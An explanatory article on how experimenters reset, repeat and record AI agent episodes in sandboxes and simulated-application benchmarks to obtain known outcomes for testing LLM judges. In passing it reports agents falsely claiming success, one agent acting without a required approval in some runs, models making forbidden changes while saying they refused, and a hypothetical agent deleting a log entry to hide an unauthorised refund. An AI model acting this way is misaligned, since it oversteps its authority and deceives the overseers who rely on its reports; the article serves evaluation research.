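# Resetting, Repeating and Recording Agent Episodes in Sandboxes

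## What must be restored, held fixed and recorded

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs commands, clicks through websites or calls other programs, reads the results, and continues until it reports that it has finished or hits a limit. Researchers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. An episode is one run on one task, from a set starting state to the point of scoring. A person or a second language model often checks the agent's work by reading the transcript and giving a verdict. To measure how good such a judge is, experimenters need ground-truth episodes, whose real outcomes they know from the state of the environment, regardless of what the agent says. Producing many of these episodes is largely an engineering problem. The experimenters have to return the environment to the same state before each run, control outside variation, and record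 what changed.

### Why tests of judges need known outcomes

The transcript alone cannot establish the outcome, because agents often report work they have not done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that announces a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 episodes by eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the environment's final state with the state the task requires. In 616 of the 1,730 failed episodes (36%), the agent claimed success in its final message. The share was close to half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated user could check the state independently.

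Advani then asked five language models, under five different prompts, to identify the false successes. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success; guessing gives 0.5. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge also received the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Calculating these figures required the database, because an experimenter who relied on the agents' messages would have counted the 616 failures as successes.

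Judges can also mark a task as failed when the agent completed it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes phone tasks where this happened because the change (a setting toggled internally, an item deleted from a database) did not show on the screen.

The need for an independent answer predates tests on agents. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model without help from experts, who supply the true answers only at the end to evaluate how well the non-experts did. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, took this design from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses its three roles. For their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an existing answer key to multiple-choice questions. People who consulted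 an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

An agent's task doesn't come with an answer key, as a multiple-choice question does. The nearest equivalent is the state of the environment after the run, but experimenters can grade by that state only if they know what state the environment started in and what besides the agent could have changed it.

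### One refund, from start to reset

One example is the small simulated support desk that Mohammadi (2026) built in *trajectory-judge*. At the start, the environment holds a customer record, an order and a written refund policy, and the agent receives a customer's request and seven tools. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount and reply. If the order is not eligible, it must escalate the case instead. The interaction ends when the agent replies or reaches a limit on time or steps. A scoring program then checks the environment for the required refund or escalation and ignores the wording of the reply. Finally, the reset removes the refund and everything else the run left behind.

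Even a task this small can depend on a good deal of state outside the orders table, once the desk runs on real software:

| State | How it can alter the next refund episode |
|---|---|
| Files | An agent edits the policy document, and the next agent reads different rules. |
| Databases | A refund row from the last run remains, so the shop has already refunded the order. |
| Process memory | The support application still holds a cached copy of the old order after the database has gone back to its starting state. |
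| Clock | The return window closes between one run and the next. |
| Random seeds | A simulated customer words the request differently, or the system generates other refund numbers. |
| Network services | The payment service is slow, offline or running a new version. |
| Accounts | A login session, a spending limit or a locked account carries over. |

Expired return windows and already refunded orders are two of the six scenarios that Mohammadi deliberately generates, and both call for a different response from an ordinary refund. A reset that misses one row, or a clock that keeps running, can therefore make the answer key wrong as well as add noise. For example, an agent that sees an order the shop has already refunded may correctly escalate the case, yet receive a failing score because the key still lists a refund as the correct action. A judge that approves of the agent's conduct is then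 marked wrong too.

### Images, layers and snapshots

Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. A container is an isolated group of processes with its own view of the files, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, memory and disk, so it can run a full desktop or a different operating system from the host's. Both can start from an image, a stored disk that experimenters can use to launch any number of identical copies.

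In Docker, a widely used container system, an image is a stack of read-only layers, each of which holds only the differences from the layer beneath. Starting a container adds a thin writable layer on top. Docker's *Storage drivers* describes what happens when containers read or change a file. Suppose an image contains a file, policy.txt, with a return window of 30 days, and containers A and B both start from that image. As long as programs only read the file, both containers use the same stored copy. If the agent in A changes 30 to 60, the storage driver searches the layers from the newest down, copies the file into A's writable layer (an operation called copy_up) and applies the edit to the copy. Programs in A then read 60 days, programs in B still read 30, and the image is unchanged.

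If the agent deletes the file, the driver cannot remove it from the read-only layer. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux documentation, explains that a marker in the upper layer, called a whiteout, hides the file below. Deleting container A discards its writable layer, including the edit or the whiteout, and a fresh container from the same image starts at 30 days again.

This method, called copy-on-write, means that resetting files takes little extra disk space. In Docker's demonstration, five containers started from one 7.75 MB image need no more space for their files until one writes something, though logs and metadata take up a little. Fresh installations of Docker Engine 29.0 and later manage layers with different components, so the details of the sequence above vary with the version.

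The writable layer also gives experimenters a rough state diff, a list of what differs before and after an episode. The diff can overstate the changes, because changing a file's permissions, or opening a file for writing without modifying it, can also trigger copy_up. More seriously, it omits changes to volumes, which are stores outside the container that remain after it is deleted. Docker advises users to keep databases and other write-heavy data in volumes. If the refund row is in one, the diff misses it and deleting the container does not remove it, so the experimenters have to restore the volume separately.

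Files are also only part of the state. *Filesystem-only snapshots*, documentation from the agent sandbox provider E2B, distinguishes disk snapshots from full ones. A disk snapshot saves only the files, so the sandbox reboots when it resumes and all running programs are lost. A full snapshot also saves memory, so programs continue where they left off. If the agent has half filled in a refund form that exists only in the browser's memory, a full snapshot keeps the form and a disk snapshot loses it. Saving memory takes space, however. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, a benchmark of desktop tasks, chose not to rely on a separate VM snapshot for every task because each would have needed gigabytes. Taking memory snapshots quickly enough to use them throughout an episode is itself a research problem.

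Memory snapshots carry a risk that disk snapshots avoid, because the saved memory has to match the disk. Virtuozzo's *Snapshot XML format*, a guide to virtual machine snapshots, warns that data corruption is likely if something modifies the disk between saving and restoring the memory. E2B's sandboxes drop outside connections under both kinds of snapshot, and restoring a sandbox does not reset services on other machines, such as a payment service.

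Copies can also share values that experimenters may want to differ. AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns that if an application generates identifiers, secrets or random-number state before the snapshot, all the small virtual machines launched from that snapshot will hold the same ones. Two refund episodes could then submit the same supposedly unique refund number to a shared payment service. But software that reads from the operating system's random device after the launch will get different numbers in each copy, so two runs can differ even if they start from an identical memory image.

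### Three separate goals

People often use "reproducible" for three properties at once: the same starting state, the same course of events given the same actions, and a complete record. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a benchmark built on self-hosted websites, treat the first two separately. They supply scripts that return the sites to a fixed initial state. They also model the sites as deterministic, which one can write as

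s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)),

where s(t) is the state at step t, a(t) is the agent's action and T is the rule by which the environment responds. Resetting fixes s(0). Determinism is a property of T, and it holds if the same action in the same state always has the same result. A complete record keeps the actions, the responses and the changes of state along the way. None of this makes the agent repeat itself, since a language model that samples its output at random may choose different actions from an identical start.

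The refund task shows that a setup can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the experimenters restore the whole environment exactly, and the agent makes identical calls on Monday and Tuesday. The live payment service responds on Monday but times out on Tuesday, so the runs differ even though they started from the same state. If the experimenters saved only the agent's final replies, they cannot find out why.

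If we replace the payment service with a simulated one that always gives the same response in the same state, and simulate the clock too, but leave Monday's refund in the database, Tuesday's eligibility check will reject the order every time it runs from that state. The environment is deterministic, but the two runs started from different states. This setup also produces no log.

A company could log every call, response and database change at its real support desk. The log would show what happened to a given refund, but nobody could restore the customer, the bank and the date to their earlier state for a second attempt.

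The record matters most when an agent reaches the right outcome through the wrong conduct. In Mohammadi's support desk, an agent can refund the correct amount without the required eligibility check. The reply and the refund are the same as in a correct run, so only the list of steps reveals the fault. Mohammadi produced such cases by taking correct scripted runs, editing one step and replaying the edited calls in a fresh environment, which gave 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. For the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter judge model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these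 faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

A full record does not make up for a weak judge, because an 8-billion-parameter model given the same record also flagged every clean run. The faults are artificial and the desk is simple, so the rates probably do not carry over to real agents. Comparing a faulty run with its clean counterpart is still sound, because Mohammadi knows exactly where the two differ.

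That method depends on the other two properties. If the starting state is known and the environment is deterministic, experimenters can regenerate every response and intermediate state from a saved list of calls. If the environment is not deterministic, a replay may produce different responses, so experimenters have to record the original ones as they arrive.

### When an outcome is final and when runs are separate

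Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, define an episode's endpoint as the moment when the evaluator stops requesting actions from the agent, and point out that operations the agent started may still be running then. They separate two conditions that claims of "cleaning up" tend to merge. Outcome finality holds when no later event can change the scored outcome. Cross-unit separation holds when one episode cannot change another's starting conditions or outcome. A unit is whatever the analysis counts as one observation, normally a single episode.

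Suppose the payment service accepts the agent's refund request and queues the transfer. A scoring program would record a failure if it checked for the money immediately and a success if it checked ten minutes later. Waiting until the service reports that the transfer has completed, failed or been permanently cancelled makes the outcome final. But if the next episode uses the same customer account, it starts with the completed refund already there, so the runs are not separate. Giving each episode its own account and database protects the next run, but the first run's label is still provisional if it was scored before the transfer. Casheekar and Tangirala produced both failures in a controlled replay with deliberately delayed writes.

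Whether an outcome is final depends on the claim being made. A snapshot at the endpoint can show that a refund was visible then, but not that it went through within 24 hours. The rest of the environment may keep changing, as long as nothing in it can alter the outcome in question.

Before restoring anything, the experimenters need to let pending work finish, or cancel it and confirm the cancellation. If they restore a shared database while the transfer is still in the queue, the transfer can change the restored copy after they have checked the starting state. An ordinary log may not reveal the problem, because it can include the refund request and the acknowledgement but not what happened to the transfer. When the evidence doesn't establish the outcome, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend that the evaluator report it as unresolved. If two episodes remain connected, the analysis should either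 model the connection or count the pair as one observation.

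## AppWorld, τ-bench and Thinkingbox: simulated applications whose whole state is a database

Experimenters have the most control when they write the applications themselves, keep all the state in a database, and make every tool call finish its writes before it returns. No transfer can then remain queued after the agent stops, and reloading the database removes everything the run left behind. Casheekar and Tangirala note that such a simulator can satisfy outcome finality and cross-unit separation by construction. In the 600 control trials of their replay, where every write finished before the call returned, the score at the endpoint always matched the final outcome.

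Three benchmarks keep the whole state of their simulated applications in a database. τ-bench (2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. AppWorld (2024) imitates everyday apps such as Venmo and Spotify, which the agent operates by writing code. Thinkingbox (2026) simulates support desks in five businesses. All three grade the final state of the database, but they differ in how they treat changes that nobody requested.

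### How each one resets and scores

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) stores the data for each domain in structured text files and implements the tools as Python functions. The retail domain has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of its 15 tools can change the data. The tools are deterministic, and every attempt at a task starts from the same records, so a reset only requires reloading the files. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see.

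The score is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome that the annotators specified, and r_output is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. According to her instructions, she prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the correct database contains the return and no other change. The agent can look up any number of records, since lookups don't change the database.

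The annotators had to word each instruction so that the task had only one correct outcome. If an instruction did not mention the customer's preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer could choose a different one from run to run, which would change the final database. The annotators tested each instruction by running an agent and reading the result, and they revised the wording until they found no ambiguity. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked every task with a low success rate. Yao and colleagues warn that an episode with a full score may still not be successful, because an agent can issue the correct return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

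Thinkingbox, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), uses the same basic design. Its 507 tasks come from a retailer, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk, all fictional. Before each attempt, the sandbox restores the task's initial records and opens a separate tool session, so attempts share no database rows, cached tool state or side effects. Afterwards, a program compares the database with a golden state, the single final state reviewers accept as correct. For 30 tasks, a language model also checks one requirement on the agent's last message, such as not disclosing a hotel's confidential classification.

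The program compares hashes, short fingerprints that differ if the data differ. This shows only whether the data match, so when the hashes disagree, the program also lists the wrong values, missing rows and extra rows. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, follows the same procedure but leaves the caller's login state out of the hash and checks it separately. Some of its tasks allow more than one valid way to log in, and a single expected hash would match only one of them.

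AppWorld is larger, with nine apps, 457 callable functions, 101 database tables and about 370,000 rows representing around 100 people, according to *ProST* (2025). Each of its 750 tasks has a set of tests on the database changes instead of a golden state. The tests check, for instance, that the right tables changed and that existing records stayed as they were. Such tests can accept several valid solutions, but test writers have to anticipate the kinds of unwanted change.

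### Required, permitted and observed changes

A state diff makes these scoring rules comparable. Let D be the set of changes observed between the start and the end of an episode, with each change identified by its table, row, old value and new value. Let R be the changes that the task requires and A the further changes that it permits. The episode succeeds if

R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ A.

The left half means that every required change happened, and the right half means that nothing happened except what the task required or permitted. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) calls these the postcondition and the frame condition, the established terms in software specification.

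Suppose a customer at the support desk is owed $40 on order 1001, and the policy asks the agent to record the case in a ticket. The agent issues the refund and opens a ticket, misreads the reply as an error, and opens a second ticket for the same refund. The diff then contains five changes:

| Observed change | Status |
|---|---|
| New refund of $40 on order 1001 | Required |
| Order 1001 changes from "delivered" to "refunded" | Required |
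| New ticket 7 for the refund, marked solved | Required |
| New "last viewed" time on order 1001 | Permitted |
| New ticket 8 for the same refund, still open | Neither |

A check for success alone tests only R ⊆ D, and the run passes because it made all three required changes. The full rule rejects the run because ticket 8 is in neither R nor A. This matters because a colleague who picks up the open ticket might refund the customer again.

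Golden-state comparison is the strict case in which A is empty. If every run starts from the same state, the final database matches the golden state exactly when D = R. Any harmless variation therefore fails, so benchmark designers must either exclude tasks with several acceptable results or list a separate R and A for each result. Li and colleagues excluded workflows with more than one defensible resolution.

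The scoring program can also miss duplicates. If it identifies a new ticket only by its customer and subject, tickets 7 and 8 look like the same change, and because D is a set, it contains only one of them when the program applies the rule. To avoid this, the program has to keep the row numbers or count the copies.

Abrich found this gap in AppWorld's tests. He took the reference solutions to 48 tasks (three variants of each of 16 templates) and repeated the last write in each. The tests passed 39 of the altered runs. In 33 of those, the repeated call added no counted write, so Abrich did not treat the passes as errors. The other six passes were errors, and they covered every variant of two templates. In one template, the agent asks colleagues on Venmo for their share of a dinner. The altered run sent four requests instead of three, but the tests matched requests to expected shares by recipient,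 so the duplicate fell into the same entry as the original. In the other template, the altered run added the same song to a queue twice.

Adding one count to each template's tests fixed both. The patched versions rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs, but they still did not enforce the whole frame condition. In an archived run on the song task, an agent also started playing music, which nobody had requested, and both the original and the patched tests passed the run.

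Abrich wrote the edits after reading the tests, so the two templates out of 16 don't show how common such gaps are. For the other half of the rule, by contrast, the tests rejected all 168 omissions and wrong values that he planted in AppWorld runs. Repeated writes also occur in unedited runs, since 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline results made the same payment request twice.

The form checker in WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on the commercial platform ServiceNow, compares the requested fields with the saved record but relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to other fields. Submitting the form loads a new page, which can erase the script's warning. When Abrich called the checker once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid test runs that had filled in an extra field. Calling it after every entry caught many of these errors, but all eight runs that filled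 an extra text or reference field last still received full reward. The saved records from the 36 runs contained the unwanted values, so a diff of those records would have exposed them.

A diff between the start and end states can also miss some actions, because it contains only net changes. If the agent refunds the wrong customer and then reverses the payment, the final balances may be correct. If it opens a restricted record and closes it again, the database may not change at all. Counters that increase with every write, such as those AppWorld keeps for each table, can reveal the reversed refund, but only a log of the calls can reveal the read.

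### What repeated runs produce

Resetting takes little effort, so experimenters can run the same task many times. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks, for a total of 10,140 episodes per model. The table shows five of these models, with task counts derived from the published results.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks with both outcomes |
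|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 | 415 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra tends to solve a task every time or never, while Kimi-K3 solves almost every task sometimes. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this kind of consistency. It is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, they estimate its pass^k as C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and then average over tasks.

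With 20 attempts and k = 20, this estimate counts only the tasks that a model solved every time. Li and colleagues describe a more lenient formula, (c/n)^k, under which a task solved 19 times out of 20 contributes about 0.36 instead of zero. They report pass^20 as 47.5% for Claude Opus 5, 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3. The Opus 5 figure equals 241 out of 507, so it appears to come from the stricter formula. The other two figures are higher than their counts of fully solved tasks would give, so it is safer to compare the models by task counts.

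The last column is probably the most useful for experimenters who want to test judges. A task with both outcomes gives them a success and a failure that began from the same records and the same request, so a judge that only recognises difficult tasks cannot tell the two apart. A less consistent agent is a better source of these pairs, and Kimi-K3 produces them on more than three times as many tasks as Astra.

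Many failed attempts would also pass simpler checks. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent finished cleanly after making at least one call of a type that can change data. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. The database comparison found unwanted changes in 43% of the failures and missing changes in 25%, and some had both. A success-only check would not have accepted all of that 43%, since many of those runs also contained wrong values or lacked something the task required.

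One failed attempt shows the difficulty a judge faces. An employee with read-only access to an admin tool asked for write access. The agent's request failed because the employee already had some access, but the agent told him it had updated his access. The expected database had 13 access records and a new support ticket, while the actual one had 12 records and no ticket.

The labels need care when used to grade judges. Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed request to the model's provider, as unsuccessful attempts, so a judge test should mark those attempts separately. For 477 of the tasks, the score ignores the agent's final message, so an agent that makes the right changes but describes them wrongly still passes. A judge who objects to that description has found a real fault that the label does not cover.

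Repetition matters even more for rare harmful actions. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave agents 20 tasks in a simulated company and used database diffs to find irreversible changes outside the task's scope. Across 2,128 runs with nine models, no task in the main test group led to such changes every time. In one task, the agent had to wait for an approval board to authorise a change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. One family of models sometimes made the forbidden change but said it had refused, so a judge who relied on that claim would have recorded a safe refusal.

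### Clocks and random numbers

A task that depends on the date has to set the date as well as reset the database. In one Thinkingbox task, a customer complains about a mixer that should have arrived on 16 September 2025. The policy treats a stalled package as delayed once it is more than seven days late. The task sets the date to 1 October, so the package is 15 days late in every run. If the task used the real date, the package would get later with each passing day. It would not have counted as delayed in the first week, so the answer key would have been wrong then, and it would now be more than a year late.

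The simplest solution is to freeze the clock, so that every request for the time returns the same value. This breaks anything that measures elapsed time. Timeouts never expire, scheduled jobs never start, and two tickets created one after the other have identical timestamps, so sorting by time cannot recover their order. Thinkingbox's published traces show a clock that is controlled but still advances. In one, the agent creates a ticket at 13:00:05 and marks it solved at 13:00:10. The golden state for another task specifies that the ticket was updated at exactly 13:00:10. Experimenters can include timestamps in a golden state only if they control the clock this closely.

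AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Android phone apps, instead sets the emulated phone to the same date before each task and then lets the clock run. Timeouts and scheduled jobs work normally, and "next Tuesday" means the same day in every run. But the clock advances further during a slow model's episode than a fast one's, and an episode that starts shortly before midnight could cross into the next day. The phone's date also differs from the real date, so an app that contacts a live website may reject the site's security certificate as not yet valid.

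With simulated time, the environment's own software decides when the clock advances. Meta's Agents Research Environments, the platform for the Gaia2 benchmark, does this so that events such as incoming messages can occur while the agent is working. Experimenters can then test whether an agent notices a change of plan without waiting hours for it. But every app has to read the simulated clock, and a program that asks the operating system for the time will get the wrong answer. The designers must also decide how much simulated time passes while the model generates a response. If they use the actual delay, a busy server can postpone the agent's action until after the arrival of a message that it would otherwise have preceded. A fixed duration makes runs more repeatable but removes real differences in speed between models. Software that has to run on the real clock has other problems, such as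 code tests that fail after a certain date and clocks that jump when a saved sandbox resumes.

Random choices can be repeated with a seed, a starting number from which a program generates the same sequence of random-looking values each time. AndroidWorld uses seeds to choose details such as names and dates, so the same seed recreates the same task. A seed affects only software that uses it. Abrich assigned three seeds to each candidate field in WorkArena, but 27 of the planned comparisons failed their configuration checks because the benchmark gave every new hardware task a fresh serial number.

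The simulated customer is harder to hold constant. In Thinkingbox, the first message is the same in every run, but a language model generates the later replies with some randomness. Li and colleagues used two other models to check 19,390 of these replies for contradictions or unsupported claims that could affect the task. The models flagged 6.3%, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% to 23.9% depending on the agent. If the customer invents an order number and the agent acts on it, the database correctly shows a failure, but the agent may have behaved reasonably.

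A seed won't always solve this, because some model providers don't accept one, as with Mistral-Large-3 in the Thinkingbox tests. Experimenters who need an exact repeat can save the customer's replies and the agent's calls and play them back, as Mohammadi did with scripted refunds. But playback can't show how a different agent would have responded, because the saved replies may no longer fit the conversation.

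### When the environment changes by itself

In a simulated application, nothing changes unless a tool or the simulation changes it. But on a whole disk, the operating system writes logs, browsers fill their caches, and programs update timestamps even if the agent does nothing. A single hash of the disk is then useless, because one new log line changes it. A file-by-file diff still works, but every run will fail the rule D ⊆ R ∪ A unless A is broad.

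The easiest way to fill A is by location, for example by permitting any change in the log folder. But an agent could then hide an unauthorised refund by deleting its log entry, because the only change on the disk would be in a permitted location. A narrower rule could allow the log to gain lines but not lose them, and allow a timestamp to move forward but not back. Someone has to write such a rule for each kind of file and revise it when the software changes.

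Khurdi's database method shows how to find the entries for A by measurement. The program saves the complete final state before the sandbox deletes it, matches rows by their identifying keys, and ignores a fixed list of columns that vary on their own. To check that list, Khurdi replayed the same actions in separately prepared databases. Only columns that recorded the real time differed; even the generated identifiers matched. The same test on a disk would probably find many more differences, and the experimenters would have to inspect them before deciding to ignore them.

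An alternative is to estimate what would have happened without the agent. In research on side effects in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, the state used for comparison is called a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. The starting-state baseline, which is the ordinary before-and-after diff, attributes every change to the agent, including changes the agent did not cause. In the paper's example, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent penalized for any irreversible departure from the starting state learns to take the sushi off the belt so that the customer can't eat it.

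The inaction baseline is the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing throughout the episode. The eaten sushi no longer counts against the agent, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline can create the opposite incentive. If the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that will break it, the rescued vase departs from the baseline, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues favour a third version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. They have to simulate both branches forward to catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. In a sandbox, this would require saving the state before every action and running a second branch from each saved state.

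These incentives arise when developers train an agent on the penalty. To score finished episodes, developers can apply the inaction baseline by running the environment once without the agent and subtracting the changes in that run from the changes in the agent's run. If the environment is deterministic and its background activity does not depend on the agent's actions, this leaves exactly the agent's changes.

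Subtracting a do-nothing run fails in chaotic systems, where a tiny difference grows until two runs have little in common. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses a grid of living and dead cells whose patterns grow, move and collapse according to fixed rules. Some levels also add new cells at random. If there is any randomness, or any uncertainty about the starting state, a do-nothing run shows only one of many possible futures, so subtracting it leaves differences that arose by chance.

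Similarly, on a computer, opening an order page may delay a background job by a few milliseconds, so that the job writes its log entries in a different sequence and gives its temporary files different names. These differences remain after the subtraction, though they don't matter. The subtraction can also hide an agent's mistake. If a cleanup job deletes an old order in the do-nothing run, and the agent wrongly deletes the same order a minute before the job starts in its own run, the deletion appears in both runs and is subtracted out.

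Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare distributions instead of single states. They continue the world for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, do the same for a run without the agent, and calculate how often each type of cell appears at each location. The side-effect score depends on how far one pattern of frequencies would have to move to match the other. Two runs without the agent score zero in a deterministic level. In a level with randomness, they differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, and this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sampled states.

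Averages suit a population of cells or the size of a log better than a single refund. An average over other runs cannot show whether the agent paid a customer twice in this one. Several do-nothing runs are still useful, because they show which files change without the agent and so which entries A may need. The experimenters can then keep exact rules for the payments, tickets and customer records.

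### The price of control

This control depends on people writing the applications. AppWorld's simulated apps needed 1,780 tests of their own, apart from the tests that grade agents. Each Thinkingbox business has 27 to 38 tools and a policy of roughly 900 to 3,700 words, and reviewers inspected each of the 507 tasks. Yao and colleagues had a language model write the code that generates τ-bench's customers and orders, but they designed the databases, tools and policies by hand. After this work, each further episode needs only another copy of the database and more model calls, so Thinkingbox could run more than 180,000 attempts on a few hundred tasks.

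The simulated world is much simpler than the one it imitates. Yao and colleagues chose the simplest database designs they could because complicated ones are harder to keep consistent. A Thinkingbox business has 72 to 231 database rows. Its customers are cooperative, never deliberately misremember a detail and never change their minds. Li and colleagues do not claim that the tasks represent enterprise work as a whole. A judge who does well on these episodes has not had to deal with slow pages, irrelevant records or other people editing the same order.

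Experimenters can get some of that complexity from commercial software without writing it themselves, but they then have to work within the vendor's limits. For instance, Abrich could use only 13 of WorkArena's task templates because the terms of the hosted ServiceNow system did not permit the others.

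## WebArena: resetting web servers that several episodes share

Experimenters can avoid a vendor's limits by using open-source web software, because they can copy a whole website, run it on their own machines and delete it after use. WebArena, the 2023 benchmark of self-hosted websites, works this way. Its 812 tasks use a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and the administration pages of an online store, along with a map and an offline copy of Wikipedia. The sites hold far more data than a Thinkingbox business. The shop lists about 90,000 products, and the forum has 127,390 posts and 661,781 user accounts.

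Zhou and colleagues gave each site its own Docker image, which contains both the site's code and its database. Docker advises keeping databases in a volume, but with the database in the image, replacing the container with a fresh one from the same image also resets the data. They reported that a reset takes from a few seconds to one minute, depending on the site. They considered this a small addition to the time the language model needs anyway, and pointed out that many tasks only involve looking something up and so don't require a reset.

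### How one episode reaches another

The next episode can follow a lookup task without a reset, provided the agent didn't change something by clicking the wrong button. But the lookup itself can be affected by earlier episodes. One WebArena task asks when the user last bought shampoo, and every agent in the shop is logged in as the same customer. If an earlier agent bought shampoo for another task, the answer key will be out of date, and an agent that reads the order history correctly will fail.

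Even rare interference adds up over a long run without resets. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving behind a change that spoils one particular task. If that task comes last of 910, the chance that at least one of the 909 earlier episodes has spoiled it is 1 − 0.999^909, or about 60%. Two laboratories that run the tasks in different orders could also get different scores for the same agent.

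When several agents use one server at once, experimenters can't reset it between episodes, because restarting the site for one agent would delete the others' unfinished work. Running several attempts at the same task makes the problem worse, since they all act on the same records. Yet experimenters often want several attempts, either to collect both successes and failures on a task or to train a model by comparing its attempts. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 12 attempts per task in training.

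Interference between agents that share a server can produce false successes as well as false failures. Two of WebArena's own examples show how this could happen with 12 agents. In one, the agent must delete the reviews written by a scammer called Yoke. The fastest agent deletes them and the other 11 find nothing to delete, but a program that checks only whether the reviews are gone would record 12 successes. In the other, the agent must create a forum account identical to the user's account on the code site. The fastest agent takes the username, so the other 11 can't register it. The 12 outcomes are therefore not independent observations.

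According to Lu and colleagues, an earlier training system, WebAgent-R1, let several agents share one server, which can cause interference and unstable training. They give no figure for how often the agents interfered.

State can also carry over in the browser. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) examined runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with human verdicts. They traced some of the problems to software that had not renewed cookies and session data between episodes. Agents ended up in unexpected states, which made their failures easier to recognise. Experimenters who test judges on such runs will overestimate the judges, because it is much easier to spot an agent stuck on an error page than one that bought the wrong product. On Andrade and colleagues' own runs, which used a repaired environment and a stronger agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised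 90% of the successes but only 47% of the failures.

### What the resets cost

Those runs came from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with 910 tasks on a shop, a forum and a site for classified advertisements. Many of its tasks include pictures. The original code made it difficult to reset the sites or run copies in parallel, partly because the task files were tied to particular Docker containers. Andrade and colleagues rewrote this part and measured the time for a full run:

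| Setup | Total time | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, no resets | 2 days 20 h 9 min | 4 min 31 s |
| Original code, with resets | 3 days 18 h 31 min | 5 min 58 s |
| Revised code, five environments in parallel, with resets | 12 h 13 min | 50 s |

With the original code, resets added 22 hours 22 minutes, lengthening the run by a third. Dividing that time by 910 tasks gives about 88 seconds per reset, which is longer than the one-minute maximum in Zhou and colleagues' range. The figure is approximate because it comes from comparing two long runs, so any difference in model or network speed also affects it.

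The revised code was about seven times as fast as the original code with resets. Running five environments in parallel can make the code at most five times as fast, so each episode must also have become shorter. If all five environments were busy throughout, an episode and its reset took about four minutes instead of six. Andrade and colleagues also changed how the software waits for pages and resets, which probably accounts for much of the time saved per episode.

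Parallel copies save time but need more hardware, since every environment requires its own set of websites. Andrade and colleagues also save time by using a subset of 305 tasks, on which the success rates of five agents were within one percentage point of their rates on the full benchmark. The subset takes about four hours on the same five environments. It is useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't reduce the time or hardware that each episode needs.

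### Copying blocks instead of files

Keeping the database inside the image makes each copy of a site take up a lot of disk space. Docker's usual form of copy-on-write duplicates whole files, so if the shop keeps its orders in a single 2 GiB database file, an order that changes a few kilobytes makes Docker copy all 2 GiB. The copying can start before the agent acts, because a database server opens its files for writing when it starts. Lu and colleagues found that Docker wrote about 6 GiB each time it launched WebArena's shop.

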